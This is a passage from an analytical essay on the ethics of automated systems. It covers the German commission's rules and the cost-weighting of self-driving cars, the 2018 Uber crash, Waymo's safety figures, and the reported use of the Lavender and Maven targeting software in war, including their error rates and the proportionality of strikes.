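Germany had already taken a position on many of these questions in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of an ethics commission appointed by its transport minister in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the fourteen-person commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. One of the report's twenty rules strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable, so a car may not favour a child. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers may choose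 such a rule, but warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

The commission found it harder to decide how the number of victims should count. It says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but it also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It considers these statements compatible because they apply at different times. The first applies before any accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. If six people are equally likely to end up in any position in a crash where the car must kill either one of them or the other five, a rule of always sparing the five gives each person a 1/6 risk of dying, compared with 5/6 under the opposite rule. All six therefore have reason to want the car to spare the five. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody could have identified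 beforehand.

This argument holds only if the rule reduces everyone's risk equally. If the lone victim is usually a pedestrian and the group is usually inside a car, pedestrians gain less from the rule than passengers do.

The commission refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several once the victims are identifiable. It cites a 2006 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. It adds that if several people are already in imminent danger, it may be reasonable to save as many as possible, but its members could not agree on this. But a car in an emergency takes a rule that a programmer chose years earlier for anonymous people and applies it to a particular person crossing the road. The commission doesn't fully explain whether the rule should be judged from the programmer's point of view, when the victims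 are unknown, or at the moment of the crash, when they are particular people.

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, made some of the commission's recommendations binding. A vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The law sets no rule about the number of victims, which was the commission's hardest question.

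### Why engineers find the dilemma misleading

In the Moral Machine, the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die, which Awad and colleagues concede is technologically unrealistic. A real car can only estimate these things as probabilities, and it can usually slow down long before it has to choose whom to hit. The Ethics Commission wanted manufacturers to design cars so that such dilemmas do not arise.

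Self-driving cars routinely face ordinary choices, such as whether to move closer to oncoming traffic to give a cyclist more room. Over millions of journeys, these choices probably affect more lives than brake failures do. Engineers decide them in advance by setting the weights in a cost function, a formula that penalizes each possible path for danger, delay and discomfort. The car takes the path with the lowest total penalty.

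It makes more sense to start with the formula's weights than with the dilemma, because the weights determine how the car behaves in both rare crashes and daily driving. A car could still face the dilemma, and the formula would then produce an answer even if nobody had considered the case.

### Weighing a passenger's risk against a cyclist's

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes these weights explicit. The software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. It rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative. It then picks the remaining path that scores best on the weighted criteria, follows it for a moment and repeats the process.

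The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, rated from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go. The harm estimate depends on the speeds, masses and angle of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. For a 1,500 kg car and a 100 kg bicycle with its rider colliding at a relative speed of 32 km/h, the formula gives a speed change of 2 km/h for the car and 30 km/h for the cyclist. The planner ignores age and gender, as the German rules require.

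The penalty for risk has four parts:

- **Overall risk:** the average risk of everyone involved.
- **Equality:** the average difference between people's risks.
- **The worst-off:** the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist and can either pass close or leave more room by moving towards the oncoming lane. The risks below are invented and are given in units of one in 100,000. To keep the sums short, the example uses only the first two parts, with a weight of 1 on overall risk.

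| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Cost if equality has weight 0.1 | Cost if equality has weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Leave more room | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

With a weight of 0.1 the car passes close to the cyclist, and with 0.3 it leaves more room. Leaving more room triples the passenger's risk, lowers the cyclist's by a fifth and raises the total from 6 to 7. The car switches between the two at a weight of one sixth, so an arbitrary choice of weight can determine who bears more of the risk.

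The equality part can also make the car choose a path that is worse for everyone. For example, a third path might expose both people to an equal risk of 6, which is higher for each of them than the risk from passing close. If these were the only two paths and equality had a weight of 1, passing close would get a penalty of 7 and the third path a penalty of 6, so the car would take the third path. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Designers can avoid the problem by first discarding any path that is worse for everyone than another available path.

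Geisslinger and colleagues note that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to put more risk on cyclists and pedestrians. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from the point of view of any road user, since a planner that considers only the risk to its own car may miss the danger the car causes. Explicit weights for each road user's risk would at least let regulators see how a manufacturer had chosen to distribute it.

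Someone also has to set the maximum acceptable risk. It can't be zero, because a car allowed no risk could never move. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest starting from the safety of human drivers, but think the public will expect self-driving cars to be much safer.

The discount for responsibility is probably the most contentious part. It discourages people from stepping in front of cars and counting on them to stop, but it also means a car may do less to avoid someone who crosses in the wrong place.

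### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence:

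| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
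| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software failed to predict her path, largely because of two design choices. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had encountered people doing so. And whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions. Each time it relabeled Herzberg, it lost the record of her steady progress across the road, which was the best clue to where she would be next.

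Uber also designed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the car travelled about 19 metres. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard even to make the collision less severe. Uber had Volvo's own emergency braking switched off in self-driving mode, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

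All this left Vasquez as the main safeguard. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

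In these decisions, Uber was weighing false alarms against missed hazards and a smooth ride against sudden braking, not whose life mattered more. The decisions had more to do with Herzberg's death than any answer to the Moral Machine's questions would have had. After the crash, Uber changed nearly all of them. It programmed the software to account for jaywalkers and keep an object's history, phased out the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking system on, and put a second operator back in the car.

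### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

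Prosecutors brought criminal charges only against the safety driver, Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. The case then went back to the first office. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

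In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports the arguments at the hearing. The authorities said Vasquez had been watching a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

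Polk didn't explain her decision, so one can only guess why Vasquez alone was convicted. Negligence is easiest to prove against one person with a clear duty, and a camera had filmed Vasquez neglecting hers. Uber's failures were spread across engineers and managers, and many of their choices had a technical justification. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury considered how much of the blame was Uber's.

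Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and named a pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, notes in its summary of a talk by Elish that this can happen by accident or by design.

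Vasquez is an awkward example because she did neglect her job. But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that the more reliable a system is, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. Her inattention was therefore foreseeable, yet the plan depended on her attention, and Uber had a camera that could have revealed the problem. She can deserve some of the blame without deserving nearly all of it. Several parties in Tempe arguably met the usual conditions for blame, and one was punished, so this isn't a responsibility gap.

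The German commission wanted accountability to shift from drivers to manufacturers, operators and the authorities as cars become more automated. It also wanted cars designed so that they almost never need to hand control to the driver abruptly. Uber's car warned Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

### Are the cars safer than people?

The strongest argument for self-driving cars is that they may hurt far fewer people than human drivers, who sometimes look at their phones, drive drunk or fall asleep. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025 its researchers published a study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians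 and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The company later extended its figures to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported about 90% fewer serious crashes.

If this reduction in serious crashes holds up, it matters much more than any rule for dilemmas. The cars would have about 15 serious crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have, and only a few of those 15 would involve a choice between victims. Delaying such cars until everyone agrees on the ethics of swerving would lead to many more deaths than the best possible rule could prevent. The figures also suggest that the cars did not protect their passengers by putting people outside at greater risk, which was the main worry about selfish planners.

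This comparison has several limits. Waymo made it itself, though it relied on crash reports that companies must file with the government. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The four cities have little snow or ice. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The results also apply to Waymo's cars, not to self-driving cars in general. Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the standard Volvo system that Uber had switched off.

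Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers yet. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have one or two deaths over 127 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Waymo also does not publish the weights its cars use, so outsiders can count injuries but can't check how the cars weigh a passenger's risk against a cyclist's.

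## Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

After fighters led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240 on 7 October 2023, Israel's armed forces, the IDF, used several targeting systems in Gaza to find people and buildings to attack. Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. In it, six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war described a program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The IDF denies much of what they said.

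According to the officers, a person authorised each strike, so Lavender was formally a decision-support system, like the insurer's nH Predict, and not an autonomous weapon. A related program, the Gospel, lists buildings, while Lavender lists people.

### The demand for more targets

In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the army bombed people in their family homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence against the person, find his address and learn when he was there, which was manageable for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. It had not routinely tracked junior members before, and its analysts could not investigate tens of thousands of people individually.

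The commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, called people a "bottleneck" in *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book he wrote under a pen name. He proposed a machine that would find thousands of targets during a war, but he wanted humans to decide whether to attack.

Politicians also wanted more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts an exchange reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff said the army didn't have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu replied. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. That was more than twice the total for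 the whole 51-day war of 2014, when it attacked fewer than 150 a day.

The total does not show how many targets came from software. But an earlier +972 investigation, excerpted in Longreads (2023), reports that the Gospel could generate targets "almost automatically" and far faster than before.

### From a score to a strike

Lavender used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, Abraham's sources said. Its developers gave it information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and it searched for people with similar characteristics. The Unit 8200 commander's book lists useful clues, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses. The ratings therefore measured how closely people resembled known militants, as a proxy for belonging to an armed group.

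Officers chose a cut-off score, and anyone above it went on a list of potential targets. At first they used the list only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without asking why the program had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. B., a senior officer, spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. The armed groups' military wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

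Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The air force usually attacked at night, with the family inside, because homes were the easiest places to find people. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, which meant destroying the whole house. It did not attack junior targets in high-rises because hitting a single floor takes an expensive guided bomb. Before a strike, officers compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with the number permitted.

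The main figures come from these officers. The IDF's replies come from a statement to +972 and a longer one to the Guardian.

| Reported figure | Who gave it | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | Four of Abraham's six sources | No such kill list exists; the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| About 10% errors | Sources describing the army's own check | The IDF uses no AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist |
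| About 20 seconds of review | B., describing his own work | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths permitted per junior operative | Two sources, one for each figure | Officers assess each target individually, not by category |
| More than 100 civilian deaths permitted for some commanders | B. and others | The IDF does not attack when expected civilian harm is excessive |

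The IDF also told the Guardian that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided, and it rejected any claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

A 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre is evidence against the army's denials. In footage obtained by Abraham, he described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. His team ranked the results and set a threshold. The army first used the tool in May 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the army's statement to the Guardian, unless it had stopped using the tool or considers ranking people by their likeness to militants different from predicting whether they are militants. The lecturer also said that people, not the tool, make the decisions.

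The officers' accounts are not fully consistent either. They said that approval to adopt Lavender's list automatically came about two weeks into the war. But one of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, then stopped to save bombs. Another said that the whole list went into the tracking software a few weeks later, once Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. If E. is right, Lavender's list contributed to deaths for a much shorter time than the other accounts suggest.

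### What counts as an error

If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were marked wrongly, that is 3,700 people. Nobody has published how many of those people the army attacked.

The meaning of "wrong" is also unclear. Abraham writes that the check tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere he treats the 10% as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The two definitions differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. Identifying a clerk in a Hamas ministry would count as correct under the first definition but as an error under the second.

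A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A program trained this way would flag similar people. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition of a militant, they would have counted those people as correct identifications, and the error rate on a stricter definition would be higher than 10%.

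The choice of definition matters legally. The IDF holds that any member of an organised armed group such as Hamas's military wing is a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds the narrower view that members lose civilian protection only if their continuing role is to take part in the fighting. Under either view, working for a Hamas ministry is not enough to make someone a lawful target.

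According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Even if the program was right about the phone's original owner, the army would bomb whoever was now carrying it. Lavender also misidentified people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who talked to the same contacts because they were relatives.

The size of the sample matters less than the definition of "militant". If staff checked 300 names and found 90% correct, the true error rate could plausibly be about 7% to 13% because of chance alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000. A different definition could change the figure by more than that.

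### Base rates and the cut-off

The reported 10% is the share of people on the list who should not be there. It is easily confused with the share of all civilians whom the program wrongly flags. Wrongly flagging even a tiny share of civilians can make much of the list wrong, because civilians greatly outnumber fighters.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 are fighters, a base rate of 3%. If the program detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of civilians, it flags 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians (1% of 970,000). More than a quarter of the 36,700 people flagged are then civilians, although the program is right about 99% of civilians. To reduce that share to 10%, it would have to flag only about 0.3% of civilians.

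The next table uses the same population and adds a stricter and a looser cut-off. The detection rates are again invented, but any imperfect score involves a similar trade-off.

| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 (50%) | 970 (0.1%) | 15,970 | 6% |
| Medium | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 36,700 | 26% |
| Low | 28,500 (95%) | 29,100 (3%) | 57,600 | 51% |

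Moving from the medium to the low cut-off adds 20,900 names, of which only 1,500 are fighters. About 93% of the added names are therefore wrong, compared with 51% for the whole list. Most of the fighters were already on the list, so the program can make it much longer only by adding civilians.

B. told Abraham that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army met demand by attacking at a lower threshold. "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets,'" he said. He said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program started listing civil defence workers and police officers. He also said that 37,000 was a peak, and that the number changed with the threshold. A check that found 90% of names correct at one threshold therefore does not show how accurate the names added at a lower threshold were.

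Checking that each target is a man would catch some of these errors. If half of the 9,700 wrongly flagged people in the example are women, the check removes 4,850 of them and reduces the share of errors from 26% to 15%. But it leaves all the wrongly flagged civilian men on the list, and they are the most likely to be mistaken for fighters.

At 20 seconds a name, ten analysts working ten hours a day could check 37,000 people in about two days. A proper check would have taken far longer. At an hour a name, the same analysts would need just over a year. One source defended the short check by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant and that the army had to accept some mistakes. The army could also have made time for longer checks by attacking fewer people.

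### Proportionality

An attack on a correctly identified target can still be unlawful. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing a time and weapon that reduce the harm to civilians. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Israel has not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this wording, but the IDF says it follows the rule.

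Commanders have to make the comparison before the attack, using the information available to them, as the IDF stressed to the Guardian. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it kills far more people than anyone could have foreseen, and a reckless strike may be unlawful even if it kills nobody.

The law sets no fixed ratio of civilian deaths to fighters killed. Suppose each of two attacks would probably kill 12 civilians. One would kill a junior guard asleep at home, and the other would stop a crew about to fire rockets at a town. An allowance of 15 civilian deaths per attack permits both, because it fixes the acceptable harm before anyone has considered what each attack would achieve. A commander who weighed each attack might approve the second, but it is very hard to see how the first could be proportionate.

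A., an officer in a target operation room, said this happened. The allowance covered anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, and officers could use it without special permission. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," he said. But the IDF says officers assess the expected advantage and harm for every target.

The reported choice of bombs also suggests that the military advantage was small. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," said an officer called C. The army did have a real military reason to save guided bombs, since it might have to fight Hezbollah in Lebanon. But if killing a man does not justify using an expensive bomb, it is difficult to argue that it justifies killing 15 civilians.

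Doubt about the target should also count. Suppose a bomb would kill everyone inside a house with ten civilians and a marked man. If there is a 90% chance that he is a fighter and an 80% chance that he is at home, the strike has a 72% chance of killing a fighter. On average, such strikes kill about 14 civilians for every fighter. If he is instead one of the extra names from the low cut-off in the table, the chance that he is a fighter is about 7%. Even if he is certainly at home, such strikes would kill about 150 civilians for every fighter. A fixed allowance treats the two cases alike, since both men are on the list and both houses contain ten other people.

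### When a cap restrains

The best defence of a numerical limit is that it can stop attacks that officers would otherwise approve. "Excessive" is a vague standard that angry or frightened people under pressure may apply badly, while a number is easy to check. B. said that after the first week the army cut the allowance from 15 to five, which "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The army later raised it again.

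American forces used a similar threshold for expected civilian deaths in their campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander there, told a US defence magazine that the threshold was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. Strikes expected to exceed the threshold needed approval from someone more senior. An attack expected to kill 15 civilians departed from procedure, and Gersten had to get permission from the head of US Central Command.

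A cap on expected deaths works as a restraint if officers must still justify each attack that falls below it. Abraham's sources said that falling below the cap was justification enough, which would make it a blanket permission, while the IDF says officers must justify each attack individually. Much of the legal dispute therefore depends on what officers did when they expected a strike to kill, say, eight people.

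Officers can also treat a cap as a number to aim for. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli army had for a time limited the number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argued that mid-level officers might have read this limit as a "quota" of permissible deaths.

### Estimates, allowances and deaths

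It is easy to confuse the number of civilians planners expect a strike to kill with the number the rules allow or the number it actually kills. Sources also differ on the meaning of *naza*, the army's word for collateral damage. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* describes a strike's NAZA number as the civilian deaths the IDF considers acceptable. The Guardian, which produced *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, defines the term as the civilians the military expects an attack to kill.

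The army did not strike all 37,000 people on the list, and many strikes killed fewer people than the rules allowed. Multiplying 37,000 by the allowance of twenty civilians per target therefore overstates the death toll. It gives 740,000 deaths, about a third of Gaza's population. According to Ben Daniel, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths in the whole war by February 2026, including fighters.

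A strike can also kill more people than the rules allow if the estimate of how many civilians are present is wrong. Suppose 20 people normally live in a building and half the neighbourhood has fled. A program might expect ten people there, which is within a limit of 15. But families tend to leave together, so the building may be empty or have all 20 inside. Abraham reported that automated software miscounted the civilians in houses, and that on several occasions the target was not there.

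Counts of the dead are better evidence of what happened. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* mentions 136 strikes, documented by the London group Airwars, that each killed at least 15 people. Abraham cites United Nations figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families. That fits the officers' account of attacks on homes, but it cannot show whom the army was aiming at or whether any of the names came from Lavender.

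### What later reporting established

The claim that Israel loosened its rules has the strongest confirmation. The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters story about the New York Times investigation, reports that the army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. This matches the higher of the two figures Abraham's sources gave. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to select and vet targets, according to Country News. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* adds that the newspaper found the army had used disputed methods to estimate the risk to civilians and had relied on less intelligence when attacking than in earlier wars.

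Less is confirmed about how Lavender itself worked. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF gives outsiders access to its systems. RUSI thinks the evidence suggests that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

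The documentary *‘NAZA’* added more witnesses in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They had published some of the testimony in earlier reports, so the film is only partly independent evidence for the 2024 claims.

The IDF rejected the allegations in the film *NAZA* and said nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. According to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026), it called the claim that it had approved such a strike "completely false". Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026) reports a longer rebuttal in October, in which the IDF also denied letting AI select targets.

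The fullest case for the army is Zlochin's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (2026). Zlochin argues that Western militaries routinely estimate civilian casualties and that the law requires them to consider foreseeable harm. An officer who helped develop the IDF's process said its purpose was to reduce deaths by changing the weapon, warning residents or cancelling the strike. Zlochin also argues that intelligence officers don't make the final decision, which comes after reviews by planners, commanders and lawyers. The IDF had already made a similar point about the documentary's witnesses, and the Guardian replied on 1 October that the witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation.

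Zlochin's point about the witnesses' roles applies to only part of their testimony. Intelligence officers may not know how often a commander later cancelled a strike, but they are well placed to know how the army compiled its lists, where it set the cut-off and how long they themselves spent on each name. An army can also have a good process for estimating how many people a strike will probably kill and still set a very permissive limit on that number.

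By late 2026 the death toll was less disputed. Ben Daniel notes that Israeli military officials, who had questioned the Health Ministry's figures throughout the fighting, reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 in January. Nobody had established how many of those deaths came from strikes that began with a Lavender score, and Lavender's true error rate was still unknown.

### What the software did and what commanders decided

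According to the officers, software ranked people, tracked them and estimated how many others were in a house. Commanders chose to target every junior militant, attack them at home and accept the civilian deaths. A flawless version of Lavender would have avoided the 3,700 mistakes, but it would not have changed those choices, and strikes on correctly identified fighters would still have killed civilians in the same house.

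Analysts could have used the same ranking more cautiously, treating high scores as a guide to whom to investigate, which is close to what the IDF says its tools are for. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violated the laws of war. The objection to Lavender is strongest where the fault lies in the program itself. If its developers labelled civil defence workers as militants, even careful officers would have received a bad list. The allowance of 15 or 20 deaths, by contrast, was an order that an army could also have issued with a handwritten list.

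Ben Daniel goes further, arguing that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. This is probably too strong, since an army with enough bombs can destroy a city without a list of names, and one of Abraham's sources described the army toppling evacuated high-rises just for "deterrence". More plausibly, the software let the army keep presenting its strikes as attacks on particular suspects long after it had run out of people analysts had investigated. Proportionality offers little protection against this, because it applies to one attack at a time and sets no limit on total deaths.

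B. said that everyone in the operation room had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical method far more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The machine may well be more reliable on any single name, though no published figure shows how often human analysts chose the wrong person. But human analysts would not have produced 37,000 names. At a 10% error rate, a list that long would contain about 3,700 mistakes, compared with six on a list of 60 senior commanders.

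B. also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told Abraham.

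## Project Maven and the value of human approval

Israel and the United States both defend their targeting software by saying that a person makes the decision to strike. That decision can involve very little scrutiny, as the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name described. The main American programme, Project Maven, has a longer history, from its first use in Somalia in 2017 to the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon started it because drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped until its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir then became the main contractor.

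### What Maven does

Maven includes several AI projects, and the Maven Smart System combines their results on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a user can go from spotting an object to attacking it without leaving the program.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around possible targets in drone or satellite imagery | Checks the labels |
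| Data fusion | Puts video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Compares the sources |
| Target management | Carries a target from one stage to the next | Selects the target |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons, for example by time to strike and fuel | Compares them and picks one |
| Strike | Transmits the order and shows the effects | Gives the order |

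The detection models recognise kinds of object, such as people and vehicles. Unlike Lavender, they don't rate how likely a particular man is to belong to an armed group, so users have to decide from other intelligence whether the people in a vehicle are lawful targets. Language models also help analysts query the data and look for patterns. The language model used in the Iran war was reportedly Anthropic's Claude.

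Maven's main advantage is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But it was less accurate than human analysts, correctly identifying objects about 60% of the time compared with their 84%, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Maven has changed quickly, so these figures may be out of date, but errors like these are why people need to check how it labels objects.

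In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 history of the programme. She said Maven's developers counted six points in the targeting process where a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another, a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still makes the final decision to strike, but US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a person's approval of every attack. Manson thinks this wording implies something closer to supervision.

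### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports this in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, citing Manson's book, which first revealed Maven's part in the raid.

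The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were driving him home from their work at an olive press. The Pentagon said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots.

The broadcaster NPR sued for the military's confidential report on the incident and described its contents in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). The van drove 165 metres along a road towards American troops before anyone tried to stop it. An aircraft then fired 15 to 20 metres ahead of it. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

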